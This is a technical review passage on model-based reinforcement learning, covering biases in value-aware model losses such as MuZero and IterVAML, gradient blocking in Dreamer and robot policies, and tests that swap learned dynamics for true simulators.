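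Voelcker and colleagues call these the (m, b) value-aware model losses. They cover four familiar methods:

| Method | Model steps (m) | Real rewards in the target (b) | What the loss updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference (TD) learning | 0 | 1 or more | Value function |
| IterVAML | 1 or more | 0 | Model |
| TD-MPC | 1 or more | 1 | Both |
| MuZero | 1 or more | 1 or more | Both |

TD learning is the standard way to train a value function from real transitions, without a model. MuZero's full loss also has a term for the current observation, where m = 0, so part of the loss is ordinary TD learning. The loss can favour a wrong model or value function because of its other terms, in which the model takes at least one step.

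### Why a correct random model pays a penalty

A training loss often replaces a target that nobody can compute directly. Voelcker and colleagues call such a loss calibrated if everything that minimises it also minimises the target. For the model, the target is the squared difference between the average value of the next state according to the model and the average in the environment. The agent can't compute the environment's average, so it compares one imagined next state with one real next state.

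Let V̂ be the value of the imagined state and Y the value of the real one, with averages μ̂ and μ. Their difference splits into three parts:

V̂ − Y = (V̂ − μ̂) + (μ̂ − μ) − (Y − μ).

Now square this and take the average. The cross terms vanish because the two states are independent draws and each deviation averages to zero. This leaves

E(V̂ − Y)² = (μ̂ − μ)² + Var(V̂) + Var(Y).

The first term is the real target. Var(Y) comes from the environment and is the same for every model. Var(V̂) adds a penalty to any model whose predictions vary in value, including the correct one.

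Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, with equal odds. The average is 5.

| Model | (μ̂ − μ)² | Var(V̂) | Var(Y) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 0 or 10, equal odds | 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Always a state worth 5 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Always a state worth 7 | 4 | 0 | 25 | 29 |

The correct model incurs a penalty of 25 because its imagined outcome disagrees with the real one half the time. A model that always predicts a state worth 5 avoids this penalty and still gives the correct average value. Always predicting a state worth 7 also gives a lower loss than the correct model, although it overestimates the average value by 2. If the only states in this world are worth 0, 7 and 10, always predicting the state worth 7 gives the lowest loss.

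Averaging *k* imagined states before the comparison reduces the penalty to Var(V̂)/*k*, so the correct model's penalty falls from 25 to 6.25 when *k* = 4. Some bias remains. In the world with values of 0, 7 and 10, the best model under this loss now has an average of 5.5, which is closer to the correct average of 5.

Voelcker and colleagues estimate the variance penalty from the samples and subtract it. The variance here comes from the model, which the agent can sample as often as needed. In a well-known related problem, the variance comes from the environment, and an agent usually can't return to the same state to draw a second outcome. The corrected loss is calibrated, but it doesn't identify the true dynamics. The correct model and the one that always predicts 5 both score 25, as expected from a loss that measures only value equivalence.

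*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives a small game in which always predicting the average is harmful. The agent's first move takes it to room A or room C with equal probability, whichever action it chooses. In A, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0, and in C the rewards are reversed. The recorded data come from random play. Jiang scores models on the rewards they predict, which is another simplified version of MuZero's loss.

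The true model has a loss of 1/2, because half of its imagined rewards are wrong by 1. A wrong model that always generates a room B, where both directions give a reward of 0.5, has a loss of only 1/4. Random play has its correct value of 0.5 under both models. But a policy that goes left in A and right in C gets a reward of 1 every time, and the wrong model values it at 0.5 because merging the two rooms loses the information that this policy uses.

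### A perfect model can still teach wrong values

Unlike IterVAML's loss, MuZero's also trains the value head, which causes a further problem. Voelcker and colleagues show the problem by replacing the learned model with the true environment, which removes all model error.

Suppose there are two possible next states, A, worth 0, and B, worth 10. The perfect model samples each of them half the time. When it samples A, the real run has gone to A half the time and to B half the time, so the value head's targets are 0 and 10 equally often. The output for A that minimises the squared error is therefore 5, and the same is true for B. The loss pulls the two values together even though A and B share only the state that came before them.

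| Value of A | Value of B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 |
| 0 | 9 | 45.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |

The correct values in the first row have the highest loss of the three. Like the step from the first row to the second, the general proof shrinks the correct value function slightly and shows that the loss falls. The printed version drops a minus sign here, but the conclusion holds. The proof covers b = 1. According to the paper, longer rollouts and longer targets will often make the bias worse, because the values then vary more.

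An agent with these values can't choose sensibly between an action that always leads to A and one that always leads to B. In MuZero, the ordinary TD term on real states pushes the values toward the correct ones. If it had the same weight as the one-step term in this example, the value head would output 2.5 for A and 7.5 for B. The agent would then rank A and B correctly but underestimate the difference by half.

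Subtracting the variance doesn't repair the value head the way it repairs the model. The corrected loss depends only on the average value over A and B. The pairs (0, 10), (5, 5) and (10, 0) all have the right average, so they all have a loss of 25, even though (10, 0) reverses the values of the two states. Learning the value of each state requires a loss with m = 0, which matches every real state with its own outcome.

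### Correcting the model does not clear the value head

Suppose an engineer suspects the dynamics model and replaces it with the true simulator throughout training. The value head still learns 5 for both states. If the engineer then suspects the value head and trains a new one from scratch with the same loss, the new head also learns 5 for both.

Swapping heads between two agents trained with different random seeds wouldn't reveal the fault either. Both heads make the same mistake, so the swap changes nothing and the interaction effect is zero. The training loss causes the error and no module has adapted to another's errors, so replacing any module with a retrained copy doesn't remove it. A substitution test keeps the loss fixed unless the researcher changes it.

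A check on averages would also miss the problem, since the mean prediction of 5 matches the mean return. Finding it requires comparing the value head's output with the observed returns separately for A and B. If retraining the head on the same real data with an ordinary TD loss then moves the values to 0 and 10, the joint loss was responsible.

The model can have the same kind of hidden fault. In the world of 0, 7 and 10, a random model trained with the uncorrected loss learns to predict 7 even when the value head is perfect. A perfect partner therefore isn't enough to make either module learn correctly.

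### When a deterministic model is enough

Both biases depend on the variance of the model's own predictions. A deterministic model's predictions have no variance, and Voelcker and colleagues list the IterVAML and MuZero losses as calibrated for such models, even in a random environment. MuZero, TD-MPC and most of their successors use deterministic models.

The 2025 paper proves that a deterministic model can handle random outcomes for one step and one given value function. The proof requires the real states to form a compact, connected space, which roughly means a bounded region with no gaps. The transition probabilities, the encoder and the value function must all be continuous, and the encoder must give different states different latent states.

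The proof uses the intermediate value theorem. A continuous value function on a connected space takes every value between its minimum and maximum. The expected value of the next state lies in that range, so some latent state has exactly that value, and the model can predict it. The world with values of 0, 7 and 10 fails the condition because no state in it has a value of 5.

The theorem shows only that such a model exists, and training may not find it. It also covers only one value function at a time. Jiang's room B has the right value for random play but the wrong value for the best policy, so a deterministic model that fits the current value function may give the agent wrong values once its policy improves.

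Many agents add a latent-prediction loss, which can move a deterministic model away from this solution, as in the earlier example with states at 8 and 12. This does not happen if the value function is affine in the latent features. Voelcker and colleagues consider such a representation hard to learn, and it may not give stable predictions in complex environments.

In deterministic environments, a different problem comes from the amount of data rather than the location of the loss's minimum. Jiang describes a game in which only the last move matters. Moving left earns a reward of 1, and moving right earns 0. A wrong model predicts the correct reward for every sequence of moves except always going right, for which it predicts 100. In a game of 20 moves, random play produces that sequence about once in a million games, so a loss on predicted rewards would almost never expose the error. A planner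 would find it immediately, since it searches for the highest predicted reward. A loss on predicted states could expose the error with far less data, because this model's states are wrong long before the final reward.

Jiang doesn't conclude that the loss is always unsuitable, and cites work suggesting that it may be justified in linear control problems with Gaussian noise.

### Noisy humanoids in 2023

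Voelcker and colleagues had already examined the value bias in *λ-models* (2023), where they compared IterVAML with MuZero's loss. They proved that MuZero's value loss has the wrong minimum even with a correct model. They also argued that when the model and value function train together in a stochastic environment, neither reaches the right solution.

To test whether this mattered, they trained a simulated humanoid to run while adding random noise to its actions. They compared an agent using IterVAML's loss, one using MuZero's, and a baseline that trained its model on latent prediction without a value loss. All three kept their performance under light noise. Under heavy noise, the MuZero version fell to the baseline's level, while the IterVAML version lost less.

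This result does not fully fit the 2025 theory. The 2023 agents followed TD-MPC's design, which has a deterministic dynamics model, and the 2025 paper lists that combination as calibrated. The 2025 paper also attributes the problem to random models rather than to random environments, as the 2023 paper did. The drop under heavy noise may have a different cause, such as how the two versions trained their value functions.

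### Random problems, dogs and humanoids in 2025

The 2025 experiments test the theory more directly because they include random models. The first set uses 1,000 small problems with randomly generated transitions and rewards, each with 50 states and 10 possible successors per state. A temperature setting varies the transitions from nearly deterministic to uniform. Voelcker and colleagues limited the model's capacity, since value-based losses should help most when a model can't represent everything. They fixed the policy and supplied the true rewards, so any error had to come from the model or the value function.

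When the transitions were nearly deterministic, correcting IterVAML's loss did not help. As they became more random, the corrected version gave the most accurate values. The MuZero-style loss with m = 1 and b = 1 did badly even in deterministic problems, because the models' predictions were random enough at the start of training to spoil the value function. This supports the claim that the bias depends on the model's randomness rather than the environment's. Even the corrected MuZero-style loss performed poorly when the environment had little randomness, because training often stalled before the model became less random.

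The second set has seven control tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, which are among the hardest in a standard benchmark. The agents used either a deterministic latent model or one that draws the next latent state from a Gaussian distribution. In the humanoid tasks, correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved results, while correcting IterVAML's loss made a smaller difference. In the dog tasks, neither correction made much difference.

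Measurements inside the agents give mixed evidence about why. With IterVAML's loss, the correction made the model's predictions more random, as the theory predicts, but hardly changed the value error. With the MuZero-style loss, leaving the correction out slightly increased the value error but had little effect on the randomness. The researchers suspect that correcting the value function's training matters more than correcting the model's. This agrees with the example above, where a model that always predicts 5 does no immediate harm but a value head that outputs 5 for both states does.

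Whether random or deterministic models worked better also depended on the task. Random models did better on the dog tasks, although the simulator is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that random models make it harder for the value function to exploit model errors. On the humanoid tasks, the best agent overall combined a deterministic model with IterVAML's loss, so it needed no correction.

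### Training each module on its own loss

Based on these results, Voelcker and colleagues propose training the model with the corrected loss, with b = 0, and the value function with an ordinary TD loss. In the example with A and B, the value head learns 0 and 10 from real transitions. The model's loss then uses those values to check the model's predictions, without changing the values. Its gradient still passes through the value head to reach the dynamics model, so this is milder than a stop-gradient between the two.

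The separation makes errors easier to attribute, because the value head now has its own standard on real states. But the modules still depend on each other. They share an encoder, and in the humanoid and dog experiments the value head also learned from model-generated states, so model errors could still affect it. The model is also still fitted to the current value function. In the 2022 pendulum experiment, a flexible model's error grew rapidly when the value function was replaced by its next saved version.

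Keeping real rewards in the joint loss may also make results more stable. The 2023 paper found that, with smaller networks, MuZero's loss gave more stable results than IterVAML's. Voelcker and colleagues attribute this to the real rewards in MuZero's target, since their IterVAML agents computed value targets from predicted rewards.

Recent agents handle this in different ways. *MrCoM* (2025), which trains one world model for many scenarios, comes close to the proposed separation. It learns a value function for each scenario with a TD loss, fits a shared value function to all of them, and then uses the shared one to update the world model.

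In 2026, *Boosting World Models Learning via Latent-Space Value Alignment* introduced the Value-Aligned World Model, which adds a value term to the training of a stochastic world model. The term's weight adjusts automatically during training, so the agent first learns how the environment works and then focuses on what affects its decisions. The method improved existing agents on Atari games and simulated control tasks with almost no extra computation. However, the variance penalty can arise when a value term is added to a stochastic model. If the term compares single samples, it will push the model towards less varied predictions, which can happen even when scores improve.

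In *EfficientTDMPC*, Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) build on the joint arrangement. They note that reward and value heads trained on predicted latent states become coupled to the dynamics model and learn to compensate for its errors. Their agent trains the same heads to score the predictions of several dynamics models with different initial weights, and its planner averages the resulting estimates.

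Adding this ensemble to BMPC, an agent in the TD-MPC family, raised the area under the learning curve on five control tasks by 10% with two dynamics models, 22% with four and 33% with eight. Evers and colleagues expect averaging to reduce the error in the planner's estimates. The heads may also have become less specialised, because they could no longer fit the quirks of a single model. Pairing the trained heads with a dynamics model from outside the ensemble, after aligning its latent states with those the heads were trained on, would help distinguish the two explanations.

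## Dreamer and robot policies: what changes when gradients are blocked

Evers and colleagues let gradients flow between the heads and the dynamics models. The Dreamer agents block some of those gradients so that the value head's errors on imagined states can't directly change the world model.

### The gradient paths in Dreamer

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn their policies from imagined experience. DreamerV2, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), alternates between updating its world model on recorded experience and training a value head (the critic) and a policy (the actor) on imagined sequences. The world model stays fixed while the critic and actor train.

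The world model's loss at each step is

L = −ln p(x | h, z) − ln p(r | h, z) − ln p(γ | h, z) + β KL(q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)).

Here *x* is the image, *r* is the reward, and γ is the discount, which drops to 0 when an episode ends. The latent state consists of a recurrent memory *h* and a vector *z* that the encoder *q* computes from the memory and the image. The first three terms penalise wrong predictions of the image, the reward and the discount. The last term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the encoder's distribution for *z* differs from the dynamics model's prediction, made from the memory without the image. Gradients from all four terms reach the encoder.

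Dreamer's KL term trains the dynamics model and the encoder towards each other. DreamerV2 puts 80% of the term's weight on moving the dynamics model towards the encoder and 20% on the reverse. The encoder can therefore lower this term by dropping details that are hard to predict, although doing so raises the image loss. TD-MPC2, by contrast, uses a stop-gradient to prevent its latent-prediction loss from moving the target encodings towards the predictions.

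The value head then learns from imagined sequences of 15 steps, each starting from an encoded real observation. Its target is

V_t = r̂_t + γ̂_t[(1 − λ)v(ẑ_t₊₁) + λV_t₊₁], with λ = 0.95.

This target depends only on the world model's predictions and the value head's later outputs. The world model's weights don't change, so neither the value loss nor the policy loss affects its representation.

The policy's gradients can still pass through the fixed model. On continuous control tasks, DreamerV2 trains its policy by sending the gradient of the predicted return back through the imagined states to the actions. The policy's updates therefore depend on the dynamics model's derivatives, and the policy can adapt to errors in them. On Atari, DreamerV2 instead makes actions more probable when they led to higher imagined returns than expected, and this update doesn't use the model's derivatives.

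DreamerV3 separates the world model from the value function less completely. It first appeared in Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, and then in a revised paper, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. The value head trains on imagined sequences with a weight of 1 and on recorded sequences with a weight of 0.3. The world model's loss equations include no value term, but in one test, Hafner and colleagues stopped both reward and value gradients from shaping the latent states, which implies that value gradients normally reach them. These gradients probably come from the loss on recorded sequences, because it uses latent states that the encoder computes from real observations.

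According to PyTorch's documentation, experiment presets in the authors' maintained code can differ from the paper's protocol. Anyone attributing an error in a DreamerV3 agent should therefore check where that agent's code stops gradients.

DreamerV3 also acts without planning, by sampling from its policy. Replacing the value head of a finished agent would therefore not change its behaviour. A substitution test requires replacing the head during training, or retraining the policy with the new head afterwards.

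### Stopping image or reward gradients

In 2020, Hafner and colleagues tested which losses the world model needs. On 55 Atari games, they stopped either the image gradients or the reward gradients from reaching the latent states, while the image and reward heads kept learning. They used a slightly earlier version of DreamerV2. The table shows the average score relative to the human world record, with each game's score capped at 1.

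| Gradients stopped | Games that improved | Games that got worse | Games within 5% | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.25 |
| Reward | 15 | 22 | 18 | 0.24 |
| Image | 3 | 51 | 1 | 0.01 |

Without reward gradients, the reward model had to predict rewards from latent states that no reward loss had shaped. The agent still played about as well, so those states must have contained most of the reward information it needed. Hafner and colleagues suggest that such states may generalise better to new situations, because the agent did better on some games. It did worse on more games, though, and the differences were small.

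DreamerV2 collapsed without image gradients, but not every agent needs them. MuZero learns without reconstructing images, though its value and policy losses also train its encoder, which they don't do in DreamerV2.

Reconstruction can also miss small but important details. DreamerV2 did poorly on Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspect that this is because the ball occupies a single pixel. The decoder reconstructs 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels, so leaving out the ball barely raises the image loss. If the encoder drops the ball's position, the value head can't recover it from that latent state. Because the value gradient is blocked, the resulting value errors can't train the encoder to include it.

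In DreamerV3's version of the test, which covered 14 varied tasks, performance again depended mainly on the reconstruction loss. Hafner and colleagues stopped the reward and value gradients together, so the result doesn't show how much the value gradients contributed.

The relative size of the losses may affect these comparisons too. An image loss sums errors over thousands of pixels, while a reward loss covers one number, so DreamerV2's reward gradients may have mattered little partly because the image loss outweighed them.

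Reward gradients had a clearer effect in an agent without image reconstruction. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) replaced DreamerV3's image loss with a loss for predicting features of the next image. On Crafter, a survival game, the agent scored 16.2%, compared with a published 14.5% for DreamerV3. Blocking the reward gradients lowered its score to 12.7%, and removing the feature-prediction loss lowered it to 3.2%.

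Value gradients don't necessarily make up for the missing image loss. Hauri and Zenke also tested MuDreamer, which trains its world model to predict values and the agent's own actions. MuDreamer had matched Dreamer on Atari and control tasks but scored only 7.3% on Crafter. They attribute the gap to the weak training signal that actions provide in that game.

### A shared backbone or a detached reward model

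Some agents deliberately let value gradients into most of the network. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining*, present JOWA, which learns 15 Atari games from recorded play. One transformer processes the images and actions. Separate heads predict the next image, the reward, whether the episode ends, and the value of each action. The combined loss is

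L = 0.1 × L_world + L_action,

and both terms send gradients into the transformer.

Large networks often become unstable when they learn from value targets that depend on their own outputs. Cheng and colleagues use the world-model loss to stabilise this training. Their largest agent, with 150 million weights, reached 78.9% of human-level performance on the 15 games.

Because the world model and the value function include the same transformer, it is hard to attribute an error to one or the other. Replacing the whole value function would also replace most of the world model. A researcher could replace only the value head, but the transformer would still carry the effects of training with the old head.

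JOWA's image predictions are easier to check. The agent represents each image as a sequence of discrete tokens, and the tokeniser stays frozen during joint training. Value gradients can make the transformer predict the wrong tokens, but they can't change how tokens map to images. A researcher can therefore decode a predicted image and compare it with the real one without using the value head.

JOWA also uses its world model to plan, which can correct some errors in the value head. Cheng and colleagues give a bound on the error that remains. If the dynamics are exact, the bound guarantees that planning is at least as accurate as the value head alone when

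ε_r ≤ (1 − γ)ε_Q,

where ε_r and ε_Q are the largest reward and value errors. With γ = 0.9, the reward error can be at most a tenth of the value error. Like Talvitie's additive bound, this one treats the errors separately and gives no credit when they cancel.

In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) instead keep the task's gradients out of the world model during an initial exploration phase. Each agent, based on DreamerV3, explores using one of 24 intrinsic rewards, such as one for reaching situations it predicts badly. A reward model learns the task's rewards from the latent states, and a separate policy and value head learn the task, but none of their gradients change the world model or the exploration policy.

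The modules that compute the intrinsic rewards also receive latent states through a stop-gradient, so for a given type of world model, the representation loss is the same for every intrinsic reward. Apart from random variation between runs, differences between the resulting world models must come from the experience the agents collected.

Before any task-specific training, the best agent on Craftax, a faster version of Crafter, earned 51% of the return of an agent trained directly on the task. Many other exploration methods did no better there than random exploration, although some of them had beaten it on simulated control tasks.

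An agent can score low in this test even if its dynamics model is good. If the agent rarely finds rewards while exploring, the detached reward model has few examples to learn from. The stop-gradient keeps the task's losses from directly damaging the world model, but the two modules can still fail because of the same gap in the data.

### Blocking gradients in robot policies

Vision-language-action models, a type of robot policy, allow a more controlled comparison. A pretrained backbone processes images and instructions, and an action module turns the backbone's internal features into continuous movements. Researchers can choose whether the action module's errors change those features, which makes these models a useful analogue for a world model and value function trained together. They have neither of those components, however, and the models in the two studies below learn by imitating recorded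 behaviour, without a value loss.

In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that gradients from a new, randomly initialized action module damage the backbone's pretrained knowledge. They therefore put a stop-gradient wherever the action module reads the backbone's features. They consider this sensible only if the backbone also learns to predict actions directly, so they use a separate loss to train it to predict the same movements as discrete tokens. The backbone also trains on general image-and-text data.

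Because the two losses now train separate weights, their relative weight no longer needs tuning.

The stop-gradient method worked best on a task where a robot in an unfamiliar room had to put objects in a drawer. The same model without the stop-gradient had trouble following instructions. Freezing the backbone entirely also failed, because its pretrained features weren't enough to control the robot.

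The stop-gradient mattered less in other tests. A model trained for one type of robot also performed well at clearing a table without it. Models trained on general image-and-text data followed instructions well with or without it. The direct comparisons of models with and without a stop-gradient all kept the action tokens, so they don't show whether the stop-gradient's benefit depends on those tokens.

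Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the two factors independently in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* They trained driving models with and without the stop-gradient, and with and without the loss on action tokens. Within each training order, the models had the same architecture, starting weights and other training losses. The table shows the average fraction of a route completed in a driving simulator.

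| Training order | Gradients blocked, tokens | Gradients blocked, no tokens | Gradients allowed, tokens | Gradients allowed, no tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both modules together | 0.600 | 0.425 | 0.703 | 0.601 |
| Backbone first | 0.648 | 0.555 | 0.646 | 0.587 |
| Action module first | 0.597 | 0.538 | 0.625 | 0.604 |

When both modules trained together from the start, allowing gradients raised route completion by 0.176 without action tokens and by 0.103 with them. The interaction between these two training choices was 0.073, compared with 0.034 when the backbone trained first and 0.038 when the action module trained first. Gradients and action tokens therefore seem to be partial substitutes. Each gives the backbone information about actions, so adding one helps less when the other is present.

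Hancock and colleagues found the same dependence in a test on recorded driving, where they measured the distance between the predicted path and the one the car took. When both modules were trained together without action tokens, leaving gradients unblocked reduced this error by about 26% on ordinary scenes and 24% on unusual ones. With action tokens, the difference was small.

This test could not show the whole effect of blocking gradients, because the model's predictions didn't affect what it observed next. In the simulator, where they did, blocking gradients lowered route completion when both modules trained together, even with action tokens.

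Hancock and colleagues found a similar interaction with two simulated robot-arm models. In one model, allowing gradients raised average task progress from 10.3% to 32.9% without action tokens, and from 19.5% to 30.7% with them. In the other, it raised progress from 14.5% to 36.5% without tokens, but only from 22.0% to 24.3% with them.

Blocking gradients didn't consistently protect the driving models' language abilities either. When the modules trained together with action tokens, about 65% of the models' explanations of their driving passed an automatic check, whether or not gradients were blocked. Without action tokens, the pass rate on ordinary scenes was 56.6% with gradients blocked and 63.5% with gradients allowed.

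These results don't directly refute those of Driess and colleagues, who used different data and tested physical robots. Hancock and colleagues tested control of a car or a robot arm only in simulators, and trained each version once. Route completion also leaves out some safety problems. With action tokens, the driving models that had one module trained first had more at-fault collisions when gradients were allowed.

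But the driving and robot-arm results suggest that DreamerV2 did so well without reward gradients because its image loss, like the action tokens, gave the upstream module another way to learn information useful to the downstream module. A stop-gradient is likely to hurt performance more when no other loss provides that information.

Neither robot study tested whether the backbone had become specialised to its own action module. To test this, a researcher could freeze one backbone trained with gradients allowed and one trained with them blocked, then train a new action module on each. If the first backbone still gave better results, its features would be useful beyond the action module it was trained with.

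### What a stop-gradient leaves open

A stop-gradient prevents a particular loss from directly changing the weights behind the block. In DreamerV2, this removes one way the value head could shape the world model, but the two can still adapt to each other in other ways.

The value head still learns from the model's imagined states. Suppose an action earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, but the world model predicts 12. Ignoring discounting, DreamerV2's value head learns a value of 12 for the starting state. Its error matches the world model's instead of cancelling it, so comparing the two modules wouldn't reveal either error. If the world model were later corrected, the value head would keep predicting 12 until it had trained again.

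DreamerV3's training on recorded sequences reduces this error. If the imagined target is 12 with a weight of 1 and the recorded target is 10 with a weight of 0.3, the best compromise is (12 + 0.3 × 10) / 1.3 ≈ 11.5. That is closer to the real reward, but most of the error remains.

Keller and colleagues found that, on Craftax, more policy training inside a frozen world model could improve initial performance but make later learning from new experience worse. They describe this as a mismatch between learning from a fixed model and adapting to new data. The policy and value head may have become too specialised to the frozen model by fitting its errors, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

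The value head can change the world model without sending it any gradient, because it influences the policy, which also chooses the experience that trains the world model, as in MuZero. Suppose a very simple model can give only one prediction for two rooms, whose correct values are 10 and 14. If the agent spends 90% of its time in the first room, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is 10.4. If a change in the value head leads the agent to spend 90% of its time in the second room, that prediction becomes 13.6.

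Training on a fixed set of recordings closes this last route. JOWA trains this way during pretraining but leaves the gradient route open. The robot studies also use recordings, so blocking gradients can't change the data the backbone trains on.

| Agent | Value loss changes the world model | Value head trains on imagined states | Its policy chooses the world model's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2 | No | Yes | Yes |
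| DreamerV3 | Apparently, through recorded states | Yes, and on recorded states | Yes |
| JOWA during pretraining | Yes | No | No |
| Keller and colleagues' task value head during exploration | No | Yes | No |

The source of an error is easiest to identify in the exploration phase, shown in the last row. The task's value head can't have caused a fault in the world model during this phase, because it neither sends gradients to the model nor influences which data the agent collects. The world model can still cause errors in the value head.

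## Replacing a learned model with the true simulator

In a simulated task, the simulator can serve as a perfect dynamics model. Researchers copy its current state, run a candidate action sequence in the copy, and pass the real outcome to the rest of the agent instead of the predicted one. If the agent then does better, errors in the learned predictions were limiting its performance. If it doesn't, the agent may be scoring outcomes or searching for actions poorly, or its value function may be unable to handle real outcomes in place of predicted ones.

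Hamrick and colleagues ran this substitution test on MuZero in 2020. Several 2026 studies ran the same test, or a similar one, on planners that predict the outcomes of candidate actions and score them. Most of these planners have no value head and score a plan with a fixed formula, usually the distance between the predicted outcome and an image of the goal. A fixed formula can't adapt to a dynamics model's errors, so results from these planners show how severe the problems between two modules can be without that kind of co-adaptation.

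### Separating proposals from scores

In *pico-WAM*, Pandya (2026) replaced the dynamics model in one of its uses at a time. The agent plays Push-T, a task in which a round pusher has to move a T-shaped block onto a target. Its encoder receives a camera image and the exact physical state. A policy, a dynamics model and a linear readout of the pusher's and block's positions all take the latent state as input. Pandya trained all of these together in 15 runs, then froze them for the test.

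To plan, the policy acts for 12 steps inside the dynamics model to produce a proposed action sequence. The planner adds random variations to make 256 candidates and scores each one with a geometric formula, based mainly on how far the block's predicted corners are from the target's corners.

The dynamics model therefore helps both to propose plans and to score them. To score plans exactly, Pandya ran every candidate in the simulator and applied the same formula to the real positions. For exact proposals, Pandya used the simulator to generate the states that the policy responded to while producing a plan.

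Using the simulator for scoring and the learned model for proposals raised coverage by 12.2 percentage points, with gains in all 15 runs. Coverage is the largest share of the target that the block covered at any point in an episode. Using the simulator only for proposals made no detectable difference. In a related comparison, using the simulator for both raised coverage by 13.1 points, so the two replacements seem to have interacted little.

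Pandya concludes that scoring is the part to improve, but the scoring formula was the same throughout, and exact scoring only removed errors in the predicted positions. The same dynamics model was apparently accurate enough to propose plans but not to choose among them. One likely reason is that a planner choosing the best of 256 predictions tends to pick one that is too optimistic. The selected plans were predicted to make 10.9 pixels of progress on average but made only 1.2.

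Pandya also compared the shared representation with a separately trained dynamics model that works directly on the physical state. The separate model's coverage was 1.9 points lower, which could be due to chance, but its task completion rate was 12.0 points higher. Sharing a representation therefore brought no measurable advantage.

However, in a test with five training runs, preventing the prediction losses from updating the shared encoder lowered the planner's coverage by 44.3 points, from 81.7%. These results are compatible because an encoder trained only to imitate actions may discard information that the dynamics model needs, whereas the separate model receives the full physical state. Missing information explains the drop better than co-adaptation does. Separate training might be harder for a robot that has only a camera.

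### A sound score applied to bad predictions

In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied planners whose encoder had never trained with the dynamics model. The encoder, a general-purpose image network called DINOv2, stayed frozen while the dynamics model learned to predict its features. The planner uses no learned value. It minimizes a cost equal to the squared distance between the predicted features and those of a goal image, plus a small term for the robot's own position where the model tracks it.

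They applied this cost to both the real and predicted outcomes of the same plans on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door. They used AUROC to measure how well the cost separated successes from failures. AUROC is the probability that a random success scores better than a random failure, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The cost reached 0.94 on real outcomes and 0.54 on predicted ones.

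An engineer who tested the cost on real outcomes would rightly pass it, yet it is almost useless with this dynamics model. To see why, write the cost of a plan *a* as

c(a) = c_real(a) + ε(a),

where c_real is the cost of the real outcome and ε is the change caused by prediction errors. The planner minimises the sum, so it favours plans with a low real cost and also plans whose errors happen to make them look good. In the Metaworld tests, plans already known to reach the goal had a real cost of 0 but a predicted cost of about 0.58. The planner's own choices had a predicted cost of about 0.32, so it preferred them.

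Searching over more candidate plans can make this worse, since a larger pool contains more plans that the model wrongly rates as good. When Jia and colleagues quadrupled the number of candidates, the predicted cost fell in 108 of 112 tasks, but the number of tasks solved went from 45 to 43. With a second world model, the number solved rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance.

The AUROC comparison may exaggerate the problem, because many of the plans were selected for their low predicted cost. But the gap also appeared for plans that were not selected using the model. Jia and colleagues tested two world models on action sequences from recorded demonstrations in a simulated kitchen. For one model, the AUROC was 0.89 on real outcomes and 0.55 on predictions. For the other, it was 0.97 and 0.38. On Metaworld, they used the cost to select one of 30 demonstrated sequences per task. The selected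 sequence was successful in 80% of tasks when the cost was computed from real outcomes and in 50% when it was computed from predictions, compared with 45% for a random choice.

The result was different on Push-T, where Jia and colleagues scored a known solution with the planner's predicted cost. If the solution scored better than every candidate the planner had tried, they called the failure a search failure, because the planner would have chosen the solution if it had found it. Otherwise they called it a scoring failure. On the official test episodes, 29 of 34 failures were search failures with one world model, and 23 of 28 were with the other.

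They then degraded only the dynamics model, by storing its weights less precisely. In one of the two world models, 6-bit weights raised the share of scoring failures on a set of development tasks from 22% to 80%. The cost formula and the search procedure were unchanged, so the label "scoring failure" doesn't mean the scorer is the part to repair.

### Planners that fail with perfect predictions

Planning with the true dynamics doesn't guarantee success either. In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested LeWorldModel, whose encoder and dynamics model train together to predict the next latent state, without rewards or values. Both are frozen during planning, and the score is the squared distance between the predicted final latent state and the encoded goal image. They replaced the dynamics model with the simulator and kept the encoder, score and search budget the same.

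With the true simulator, success fell slightly in Two-Room, where a dot has to reach a goal in another room through a doorway, from 87.7% to 85.5%. In Cube, where a robot arm has to move a cube, it rose from 66.2% to 76.8%. The researchers attribute the failures to the search. In 86 of the 87 Two-Room failures and 127 of the 139 Cube failures, none of the planner's candidate sequences reached the goal at either planning step they recorded. When they went back to the learned dynamics model and started the search from a similar demonstration, success was higher than with the simulator in both tasks, at 98.2% in Two-Room and 88.3% in Cube.

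In *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, You, Tao and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of world model and attributed planning failures to the cost, which was the straight-line distance to the goal in latent space. In Two-Room, some places far from the goal have latent states close to the goal's by this measure. The agent gets stuck there because every small move increases the distance. They replaced this cost with the length of the shortest path through a graph that links the latent states of recorded observations to their near neighbours. With the encoder, dynamics model and search unchanged, success on goals 75 steps away rose from 27.3% to 94.6%. Searching four times as many candidates with the original cost added at most 3.2 points on any of their four tasks.

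These explanations conflict less than they seem to. The search keeps moving towards the candidates with the lowest cost, so a misleading cost can lead it away from every good plan and leave none among the final candidates. Jia and colleagues' test would also count this as a search failure, because a plan that actually reaches the goal still has the lowest cost of all. The absence of good plans among the final candidates therefore doesn't show whether the search or the cost is at fault.

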